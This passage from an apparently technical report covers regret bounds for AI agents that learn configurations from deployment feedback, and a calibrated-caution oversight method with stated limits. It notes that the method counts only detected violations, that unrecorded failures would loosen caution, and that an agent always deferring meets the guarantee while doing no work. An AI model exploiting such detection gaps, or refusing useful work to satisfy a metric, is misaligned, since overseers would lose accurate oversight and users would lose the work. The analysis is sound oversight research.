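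SParC consists of dialogues of up to five turns, in which the model sees its own earlier queries. A choice can therefore influence at most four later turns. Over 1,203 turns, the learner that rarely switches changed configuration about 12 times, while one that drew a new configuration every turn changed 1,145 times. The two learners failed on 492.2 and 489.8 turns respectively, too small a difference to say which method is better. The best fixed configuration failed on 465.7 turns, so the first learner's regret was about 26, roughly a tenth of the upper bound of 251.

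Simulations with made-up losses show that the frequency of switching can greatly affect loss. In one, mixing configurations within the last four rounds added 0.2 to the loss. After 4,096 rounds, frequent switching had an excess loss of 590, compared with 149 for rare switching. When mixing reduced the loss by 0.2, frequent switching was better by almost the same amount. Rare switching limits the effect of inherited states, whether good or bad.

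The results most relevant to deployment concern weaker feedback. The table gives the number of failures beyond those of the best fixed configuration. For SParC, the experimenters removed the earlier queries, so neither column includes a state effect.

| What the learner sees | Spider, 1,034 questions | SParC, 1,203 turns |
|---|---|---|
| The result of every configuration | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| The result of one randomly chosen configuration | 24.2 | 34.3 |
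| Only the result of the configuration it used | 24.3 | 34.2 |
| Nothing, so it keeps a random first choice | 26.6 | 40.5 |

On Spider, learning from a thousand rounds of ordinary deployment feedback led to about two fewer failures than not learning at all. The experiment involved one model and two benchmarks, and none of the learners could create a new configuration. Cursor's loop creates new weights in every cycle, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

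### Limiting observed violations

Some of these requirements disappear if the aim is only to keep bad outcomes rare. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, published in May. It adjusts how cautiously an agent acts so that the average observed loss stays close to a target $\alpha$ that the developers choose. After each action with observed loss $\ell_t$, the caution level $c_t$ changes to

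$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Caution therefore rises after a violation and slowly falls otherwise. The method assumes that every state has a fallback action with zero loss, such as deferring to a person, and that the agent always takes it once caution reaches some level $\bar c$. From there caution can only fall, so it never exceeds $\bar c+\eta$. Adding up the changes over $T$ actions gives

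$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar c-c_0)/\eta+1}{T}.$$

The bound holds for every sequence of states, including one an adversary chooses in response to the agent, and it needs no mixing, resets or known dynamics. With a target of 5% and $(\bar c-c_0)/\eta=50$, the observed rate is at most 10.1% after 1,000 actions and 5.5% after 10,000. If feedback arrives up to $D$ steps late, the excess over the target grows by $D/T$.

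Overman and Bayati tested the calibration on a text-based game with ethical violations and on 300 software problems, where a violation meant choosing a code change with a planted vulnerability.

| Target rate | Software problems | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 17.0% | |

The rates follow the targets closely, but in the software test the experimenters knew which changes contained a vulnerability. In a real deployment, the guarantee covers only the violations that someone detects. If reviewers catch half of them, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. Violations that go unrecorded, as Composer's broken tool calls did, would make the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

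The guarantee is so general because it doesn't compare the agent with other policies. An agent that always takes the fallback action satisfies it without doing any useful work. The guarantee can also fail to cover lasting damage. In the Clean/Tangled repository with $p=0$, every action in a Tangled state has a loss of 1, so no zero-loss fallback exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Developers could restore the fallback by counting only avoidable losses. The game experiment does this by subtracting the violations of the best action available at that moment. But then, as with realised-state regret, an agent that has ruined the repository incurs no loss for the state it created.
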